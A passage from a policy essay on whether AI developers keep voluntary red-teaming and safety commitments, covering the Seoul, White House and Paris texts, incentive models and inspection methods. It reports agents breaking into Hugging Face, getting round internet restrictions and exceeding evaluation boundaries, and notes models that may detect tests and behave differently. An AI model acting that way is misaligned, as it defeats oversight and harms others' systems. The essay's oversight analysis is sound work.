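One company's score can change an average considerably. For the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the paper gives an average of 17 per cent in the summary and 23 per cent in the results, because Palantir has zero in one place and full marks in another. The red-teaming figures are consistent, but with only 16 companies and three questions, one changed answer would move the average by about 2 percentage points.

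### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies' safety frameworks were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

In March 2025, METR's running list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained eleven published frameworks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the number of signatories as 20, so nine were missing from METR's list. Ten of the original sixteen signatories were on it. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Some later signatories may have had little time to publish a framework, since the British government was still adding names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

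METR counted twelve frameworks by the end of 2025, after adding Nvidia's. A later count would be weaker evidence about voluntary promises, because a company that published its first framework in 2026 might have done so to comply with California's SB 53.

The number of frameworks also doesn't show how good they are. xAI's was a draft, and OpenAI's still had "beta" in its title more than a year after publication. Critics noticed that some frameworks published around the summit contained disclaimers that let the company set aside its own limits if competitors took greater risks. The law firm Freshfields' summary of the Seoul commitments, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, mentions no such exception.

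### Late reports and faults found in time

The best-known lapses concern safety reports that appeared late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short safety report, until mid-April. The company told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model, including with adversarial red-teaming. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

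OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. OpenAI made that judgement itself, though it may have been reasonable because the company already had stronger models. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than a company's most advanced existing one. The developer is usually the first to know whether a new model qualifies, and it has an incentive to decide that the model does not.

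xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a final version within three months, but xAI did not publish one until August. In July it had released Grok 4, then its strongest model, without a model card, which also followed in August. Unlike Google and OpenAI, xAI did not offer a public explanation.

In these cases, the public could not check the tests while a model was new, which is when a hidden weakness would have mattered most. None of the cases proves that a company skipped its tests.

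Outside testing also appears to have led to repairs. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described the results of giving UK AISI and CAISI access to their systems. Government testers attacked early versions of Anthropic's safeguards before the company used them in released models. One successful attack exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that attack. OpenAI said UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. After ChatGPT Agent's release, CAISI found two flaws in it that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

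These examples are more informative than a commitment in a framework, because an outsider found a specific fault and the company changed its product. But the companies chose which examples to describe. If an institute reported a weakness and the developer released the model anyway, neither would have much reason to publicise it. The share of outside tests that lead to repairs is therefore unknown.

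### When companies rewrite their promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined such changes in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that the institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The institute fears that this will push other companies to lower their standards too.

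The index grades nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts set the grades using public data and information from the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI an F. No company received an A in any category, including risk assessment, the category closest to red-teaming.

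An overall grade is weak evidence about testing because it also covers matters such as governance and plans for superhuman AI. The three companies with an F in 민's account, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not respond to the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba, so their grades may reflect less testing or only less disclosure. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

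Anthropic made the most important of these revisions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and on risk reports.

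Anthropic's stated reason is that a careful developer who stops while others carry on could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does nothing about the other companies' models. However, every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. Evidence of inadequate safeguards from red-teaming was also enough to trigger a pause under the old policy, whereas under the new one the consequence also depends on how far ahead the company is, which the testers cannot measure.

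OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither change clearly breaks the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. But an exception that depends on competitors' actions is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds that threshold. SB 53 does not prevent such revisions, but a large developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

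### The pauses and shelved releases of 2026

In the months after these revisions, several developers slowed down or stopped. NDTV reports that in April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because it could expose security weaknesses to attackers. In August the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes how it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

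OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week pause in a kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. In September OpenAI announced another pause, covering nearly all training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes that decision to an agent that got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

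The clearest example of a test stopping a release came at the end of September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

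These decisions count in the companies' favour more than a published framework does, because delaying a model costs money and may let a competitor get ahead. They also resemble what the companies promised in Seoul. But most of the pauses followed accidents, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to start again. Apart from a few reports by outside investigators, the public has only the developers' word for what they changed during the pauses.

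A developer's stated policy can also be a poor guide to what it will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it paused some of its work that summer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of promises. The one-page accord contains four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full.

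| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking | Which tests to use, and which results are acceptable |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed | Whether the team can stop a release |
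| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Qualifications, independence, access and method |
| Board committee | To oversee the work, receive reports from inside and outside, and ensure that problems are fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

None of the new accord's four layers mentions red-teaming. The 2023 commitments named it and listed the risks it should cover, so the new accord is weaker on this point. An outside evaluator could attack a model to find out whether the controls work, but could also inspect records and interview staff without testing the model. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

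The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies does not require the companies to publish anything and has no penalty for those that ignore it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time".

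Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it does not define who may carry out the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, for instance if one hired the firm that had helped to design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties beforehand, and reports that state what the assessor did not examine. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord's text. New Californian laws, signed in October, may fill part of it by creating a process for validating AI auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

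The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concludes that the four promises do not seem to go much further than the leading developers' earlier commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The newsletter gives more weight to the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards. Competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued several of the signatories for allegedly agreeing to slow improvements to their products. A president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from that law, but if the accord gives them enough political cover to write common test methods together, it could contribute more to standardization than its four layers do.

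Little happened in public for the first two months. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and should therefore finish around the beginning of February 2027. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

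- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors are to start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could spend that month learning how each company works, but any conclusion they reached in that time would rest on criteria that the company or the auditor had chosen.

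TNOnline's *EUA* reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls. At the end of 2024, the Forum's six members included Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord, but not Nvidia or xAI. The Forum could still spread a common method beyond the accord's six signatories. Neither report mentions a promise to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders may learn in January that the companies met their deadlines but not what the auditors found.

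### Would they have done the same anyway?

Some promises that companies kept in full may have changed nothing, because they mostly described existing practice. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but the company had begun recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, eleven months before it made its promise to the White House. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first safety frameworks before the Seoul summit.

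Companies that already test a great deal have the least to lose by signing. The first seven companies to join the White House commitments scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Simply comparing signatories with other companies would mistake this existing difference for an effect of the commitments.

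The timing of the Seoul frameworks is better evidence of an effect. Six of the eleven on METR's list appeared in February 2025, within days of the deadline. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the promise probably led some companies to publish a document that they would otherwise have published later or not at all. The timing doesn't show whether the promise also made them test more.

To separate the effect of a promise from what would have happened anyway, researchers would have to measure the same practice before and after the promise, both in companies that made it and in similar companies that did not. The estimated effect is

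(signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

To take an example with invented figures, suppose outside testers spend an average of 10 days on each new model before companies sign a testing commitment and 30 days afterward. At companies that don't sign, the average rises from 8 days to 20 over the same period. Testing rises by 20 days at the signatories, but it also rises by 12 days at the other companies, so the estimated effect of signing is 8 extra days per model.

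This calculation assumes that testing at both groups of companies would have grown by the same amount if nobody had signed. With so few frontier developers, one unusual company could distort the result. New laws also complicate the comparison, because the EU's testing duty covers both signatories and non-signatories but may affect them differently. The 2023 promises came in three rounds, which would have suited this method, but Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, at the end of 2024. Nobody can now fully reconstruct how many days of outside testing each company arranged before it signed.

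A second comparison is between the testing a company promised and similar testing it did not promise. If a developer promises outside testing for cyber attacks but not for manipulation, and outside testing grows equally for both, the promise probably did not cause the growth. Cases where keeping the promise would hurt the company are the most informative, such as a bad test result a week before a launch. Delaying that launch is better evidence than passing an easy test. Researchers could identify such cases only if companies disclosed when the testing ended, what it found and whether the release date moved.

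The White House accord offers another chance to measure properly whether a commitment changes how companies test their models. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one because Microsoft has made other promises, including the Paris Declaration. The six signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, so researchers would need baseline records from before then. These would have to show what outside testing all eight companies arranged for their latest models, how long it took and what access the testers had.

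## Why would a developer follow an accord that carries no penalty?

A developer may keep a promise that no court can enforce if breaking it would mean losing customers, contracts or insurance cover, or would weaken its defence in a lawsuit. The Paris Declaration leaves it to others to impose all these consequences and does little to help outsiders notice a skipped test. Non-binding rules have still changed behaviour in banking and in efforts against money laundering, where governments check each other's compliance and investors react to the results.

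### Why governments sign texts that bind nobody

*Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement as one between nations that international law does not govern. Breaking one has no consequences in international law, whereas a country that breaks a treaty may owe reparations or face countermeasures. Governments routinely sign non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues collected more than three thousand that the United States had made over three decades, so the lack of a penalty in Paris is weak evidence that the signatories were not serious.

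By the same definition, a non-binding agreement may also contain precise obligations and even a way to enforce them. For example, the Paris signatories could have promised 240 hours of red-teaming for each model without creating a treaty.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives several reasons for choosing a non-binding text, one of which is that countries sometimes only need to settle on the same rule, and then none of them gains by departing from it. A common report format could work this way, since a developer has little to gain from using a different template. But a developer can gain by skipping the red-teaming itself, which costs money and can delay a launch.

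Another reason is that penalties between states destroy value. Retaliation hurts both sides, and a lost reputation hurts the offender without compensating anyone. In a separate article, Guzman contrasts this with domestic law, where the party that breaks a contract pays the other. A fine on a developer also transfers money, in this case to the government. The argument therefore better explains why France and Canada did not threaten each other with sanctions than why the companies face no fines.

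Non-binding rules are also easier to revise, which suits a field where test methods can become outdated within months. The Seoul commitments allow companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publish their reasons, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens an approach.

Guzman and Meyer describe a case in which two rivals followed rules that did not bind them. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan then announced that the United States would respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them for several years. Each could count many of the other's missile launchers by satellite and respond to a violation. A developer could not respond to a rival's violation in the same way, because it cannot see whether the rival spent 240 hours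 on red-teaming or 20.

Making the accord binding would not by itself ensure that developers follow it. Koremenos (2014) treats whether an agreement lacks a punishment clause as separate from whether the agreement as a whole is binding. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argues that even a binding treaty's effect depends largely on domestic enforcement and the treaty's collateral consequences. Similarly, a developer's reasons to keep the Paris promises have to come mostly from outside the declaration.

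### Who could make a breach expensive

Customers, employees and governments may trust a developer less once it has broken a public promise. A hospital choosing between two similar models might reject the one whose maker had exaggerated its tests. The best evidence of this pressure in AI is the rush of safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline, but anyone could check whether a developer had published a framework. Outsiders can't check red-teaming as easily, so a company that promises it and spends one afternoon on it harms its reputation only if somebody finds out. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to make a developer publish a report than test thoroughly.

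Governments can make a declaration's recommendations a condition of purchase. Under FedRAMP, a US government programme launched in 2011, cloud providers undergo a common security assessment so that federal agencies can use their services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all done so. The Paris signatories could buy only models that come with a red-team report in the promised format. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands says that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety, but does not specify any.

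Private customers could add similar conditions. *Soft Law as Governing Law* (Schwarcz, 2019) proposes that businesses choose non-binding rules to govern their contracts. A bank could then sue a developer for breaking a red-teaming standard that no legislature had adopted. A large bank might get such a clause, but a small company that needs the model more than the developer needs its business probably would not.

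Insurers have a reason to check their customers' precautions because they pay when those precautions fail. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark still appears on electrical goods. After a surge in ransomware claims around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require customers to protect logins with more than a password. Frontier AI is harder to insure because there are few past claims to calculate premiums from, and some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above that amount.

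Judges can use a non-binding text to decide what a careful company would have done. In 2021 a court in The Hague relied partly on the UN's non-binding principles on business and human rights when it ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A claimant could cite the Paris Declaration in the same way, though its wording would at most help show that a careful developer does some internal red-teaming.

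The developer could also cite the declaration as proof that it had done what its industry expected. American courts have long limited that defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although radios were not yet standard in the industry. The Paris policy makers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Such laws would make lawsuits a more serious threat, but victims would normally still have to prove that the developer's failure caused their loss.

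Companies also follow voluntary rules to influence or avoid compulsory ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found in 2000 that toxic emissions from American industry fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups, where stricter regulation was a more credible threat. Frontier developers are also trying to shape the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that one of them published the day after Trump's June executive order on AI. The blueprint would write state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, stop the states from making their own rules, and strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. A developer that already follows the state rules would lose little if they became federal law. This incentive weakens when legislators no longer seem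 likely to act.

The blueprint also shows the appeal of one procedure over many. A developer would prefer one test to ten even without the threat of a fine, but a developer seeking convenience would also favour the cheapest common test, even if it is a poor one.

### What two competing developers would do

Suppose developers A and B are about to release rival models, and each must either red-team thoroughly or skip it. The figures are invented and give each developer's gain in arbitrary units.

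| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
| A skips | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B tests, A gets 8 for testing and 10 for skipping. If B skips, A gets 5 for testing and 6 for skipping. A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Promising to test doesn't change these payoffs if breaking the promise has no consequences, so both skip and get 6, although each would have got 8 if both had tested.

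Now suppose outsiders catch a skipper with probability q, which costs it L in lost customers, contracts or lawsuits. Its expected loss is qL. Against a rival that tests, skipping is worth 10 − qL and testing is worth 8, so skipping stops paying when

qL > 2

| Chance of detection (q) | Loss needed to deter skipping (L) |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 40 |
| 25% | More than 8 |
| 50% | More than 4 |
| 80% | More than 2.5 |

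If its rival skips testing, a developer does better by testing once the expected loss, qL, exceeds 1, because skipping then yields 6 − qL, which is less than the 5 from testing. If the expected loss is between 1 and 2, each developer prefers to do the opposite of the other, so one tests and the other skips and takes advantage of it. If the expected loss is above 2, both test.

Better detection can replace a larger penalty. Suppose a developer caught skipping the tests would lose 5 through damage to its reputation, and nobody can fine it. If the chance of detection, q, is 25%, the expected loss is 1.25, which is too little to make both developers test. If complete logs and protected whistleblowers raise q to 50%, the expected loss is 2.5 and both test. The confidential channels for whistleblowers promised in Paris might therefore do more for red-teaming than the declaration's statements about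 red-teaming.

The model assumes that outsiders never accuse a developer that did test. But a thorough team can miss a weakness that another team finds, and this may look like negligence. Suppose outsiders wrongly accuse an honest tester 5 per cent of the time, and the developer loses just as much as if it had skipped the tests. At q = 25%, testing then lowers the risk of accusation from 25 to 5 per cent rather than to zero. For testing to be worthwhile, (0.25 − 0.05)L must exceed 2, so L must exceed 10 instead of 8.

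The example also covers only one release, but real developers compete repeatedly. Suppose each tests until the other skips, and then skips in every later round. A developer that skips first gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in each later one. Both can then keep testing even without a penalty, provided each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Each would still have to notice when the other skipped, and would retaliate by releasing untested models to the public.

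The model includes harm to the public only if it increases L. It also treats testing as a yes-or-no choice, although a developer is more likely to cut testing from six weeks to one than to skip it, and the shortening would be harder for outsiders to detect.

### Where these pressures fail

A race to launch can raise the gain from skipping tests well above 2. If the gain rises to 6, L must exceed 24 at the same 25 per cent chance of detection. Developers are therefore most tempted to skip tests just before their most valuable releases, which are often their most capable models.

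Vague wording makes breaches harder to detect because it is unclear what counts as one. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* gives an example from the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but gave no details on how they should decide. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* reports that studies comparing binding and non-binding obligations have not clearly shown which work better. It calls precise obligations and an effective way of dealing with non-compliance essential, and the AI declaration has neither for red-teaming.

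Self-assessment has a poor record in the chemical industry. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme, which had shared codes of conduct but at first no outside checks or explicit sanctions. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members had not reduced their toxic emissions faster than other companies, and found some evidence that members had improved more slowly. They suspected that companies with poor records had joined to benefit from the programme's good name. The Paris Declaration carries a similar risk, because a signatory can advertise its signature before anyone has examined its tests.

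Rivals outside the accord have made no promise to follow it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without broader support, especially from the United States and China. In the two-developer example, a signatory that tests gets only 5 if an outsider skips testing, and the signatory's tests do not protect the public from the outsider's model. The Paris developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from models that anyone can download, but a developer that did not sign can release such a model without acknowledging that danger.

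### Banking, money laundering and biological weapons

The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, cannot make law. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, so that shareholders would bear losses before depositors. More than 100 countries eventually adopted this standard. National regulators made it binding, and investors had a reason to distrust banks that fell short. Since 2012, supervisors from other countries have also compared each member's rules with the committee's standards and published a grade. In 2014 they gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades.

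Basel has had failures too. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the 2023 deadline for the final reforms after the financial crisis. Meeting the standard has also not always kept banks safe. Northern Rock, a British bank, met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007 and announced a higher dividend weeks before its customers queued to withdraw their savings. A developer could likewise complete every agreed red-team test and still release a dangerous model, if the tests did not cover the weakness that made it dangerous.

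The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Assessors from other countries examine each member's laws and how well those laws work. The task force then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they improve. Banks treat dealings with listed countries as riskier. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP.

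The share of countries whose laws broadly met the recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, by the FATF's own count. Its assessors found that many of these laws still worked poorly in practice. The grey list also affects weak economies more than strong ones. The United States has never been on it, although assessors found in 2016 that the country failed the standard on identifying companies' real owners. An AI version of the list would have to influence the United States above all, and this kind of pressure has been weakest there.

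The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, to build confidence in each other. In most years since, fewer than half have submitted a report, though somewhat more than half now do. Nobody routinely checks the reports. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

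| Feature | Basel standards | FATF recommendations | Biological weapons reports | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members must do | Meet numerical minimums | Follow 40 recommendations | Fill in common forms | Agree on a framework and a report format |
| Who checks | Supervisors from other countries | Assessors from other countries | Nobody routinely | Nobody yet |
| Published verdict on each member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
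| Cost of falling short | Distrust from investors and foreign supervisors | Harder access to banking and investment | Little | Uncertain |

Like the two financial regimes, the Paris Declaration aims for common technical standards, and the Network could provide experts for peer review. In its present form, though, the Declaration is more like the biological weapons reports, because it relies on what signatories choose to disclose and nobody grades them. Its standardized format could make the two even more alike, since common forms made the biological reports easier to compare without making them complete or true.

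Peer review alone would not reproduce the financial regimes' results. A country on the grey list suffers because foreign banks react, and they react partly because their own regulators expect it. Cloud providers, large customers and insurers could play a similar role in AI. They would need a verdict on a developer's red-teaming that is clear enough to act on without repeating the tests.

### Is self-regulation worth trying?

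Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The best argument for this approach is that developers know their models better than legislators do, can change a poor test within weeks, and all suffer if one of them causes a disaster. American nuclear operators reached that last conclusion after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They founded an institute that sends engineers from other plants to inspect each member, grades the plant and reports the grade to its chief executive. The industry's own insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums. Developers whose agents have attacked outsiders' systems could set up something similar long before most parliaments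 passed a law.

Critics reply that companies will keep such promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wanted the February 2025 summit to turn the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. Olson wanted a deadline for binding international laws. She compares the delay to that over seatbelts, which became mandatory only after thousands of deaths. The critics' best point is that a voluntary accord can satisfy the demand for action while companies are still behaving well, which leaves governments without a law when one of them stops.

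The nuclear example partly supports the critics, because a federal regulator that could shut down a plant backed the industry's institute from the start. A company that ignored its peers risked drawing the regulator's attention. The EU's AI Office could play this role for developers that sell in Europe. No authority in the United States or Britain has comparable power over frontier models.

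## What would an enforceable agreement need?

Inspectors could enforce a duty to red-team only if they could check four things about each model: whether the testers did the agreed work, whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the developer reported every result, and whether it made the required repairs. Methods exist for checking all four, but most depend on access that developers can now grant or refuse as they like. Governments would also have to commit to acting when a check finds a violation, which none of the seven international texts requires them to do.

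### Did the testers do the agreed work?

Suppose a developer reports 240 hours of attacks by six testers, as the hypothetical protocol requires. Inspectors could compare the report with the full log, the testers' timesheets and the computing bill, then interview each tester separately. To cheat, the developer would have to fake all of this evidence consistently, as a chemical laboratory would.

Logs are hard to inspect because they are so large. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports were often wrong,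 overconfident or missing key details. An inspectorate checking a dozen developers would need far more people, or would have to check only samples of the logs.

Inspectors could also have a second team repeat part of the test. Two honest teams can get very different success rates, so replaying logged attempts on the same version of the model is more informative than comparing those rates. If the log records 200 failures and 60 of them now succeed, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and either the log is false or the model has changed. However, repeating tests can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside partners.

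### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a safer version of its model for testing than the one it sells. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of them contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce emissions during it. Researchers had noticed that emissions were higher on the road than in the test.

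Signed records make it harder for a developer to submit one model for testing and deploy another. Before the test, the developer signs the digital fingerprint of the model's files with a secret key, so that it cannot later deny having supplied that fingerprint. It gives the inspectors the signed fingerprint and a list of the filters, instructions and tools around the model. The inspectors compare the fingerprint with that of the files on the machines that serve customers. Unless they can access those machines themselves, they must rely on the developer to report both fingerprints truthfully.

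Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a technical alternative called a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the same code and weights ran in the test and in public use, without holding a copy of the model. Some Nvidia chips already support this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state that wants to cheat.

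Inspectors could check more cheaply whether the public service matches the tested copy by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names, sending both the same requests, and seeing whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

A fingerprint can show that the tested and deployed models are the same version, but not whether the model detects tests and behaves differently in use, a danger that Apollo Research (2026) also describes. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this in emissions tests, whereas a model could learn to do it without anyone intending it.

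### Did the developer report every result?

A developer could run 20 red-team campaigns on a model and report only the 17 with the best results. If inspectors pick 5 of the 20 at random and ask for the reports, they have a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three hidden campaigns. If they pick 10, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Inspection works only if the inspectors have a complete list of red-teaming campaigns. Medicine has a partial solution to a similar problem. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, which makes unreported trials easier to notice. Red teams could register each campaign in the same way, and inspectors could compare the register with computing records that the testing team cannot edit. A tester who tries a few attacks informally and registers a campaign only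 if those attacks fail would still escape notice.

Developers currently have a say in much of what outside testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant". For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and decided which non-public information it could disclose. None of this shows that a company suppressed a bad result, but readers would have had no way to tell if one had.

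Whistleblowers can reveal unrecorded tests. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology, to work for many kinds of claims. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns promises employees protection from retaliation and tells managers to pass on serious concerns, but an employee who suspects the management itself needs a channel that management doesn't run. An agreement would have to provide a direct line to the inspectors and override any confidentiality clause that forbids using it. The company might still guess who had talked if the team had only six testers.

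### Did the developer make the required repairs?

Inspectors can check a repair through a retest like the one in the invented protocol. Requiring the repair is harder, because hardly anybody outside the EU has the power to do so. The newsletter of Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, summarises an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. An agreement would therefore have to specify which results require a repair, how soon, and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

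Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish their findings. Without a fixed limit, a developer could delay publication by delaying the fixes. The invented protocol prevents this by requiring a summary to be published after 30 days, even if the problems have not been fixed.

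### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

The closest existing practice is to place outside evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions for taking such evaluations seriously.

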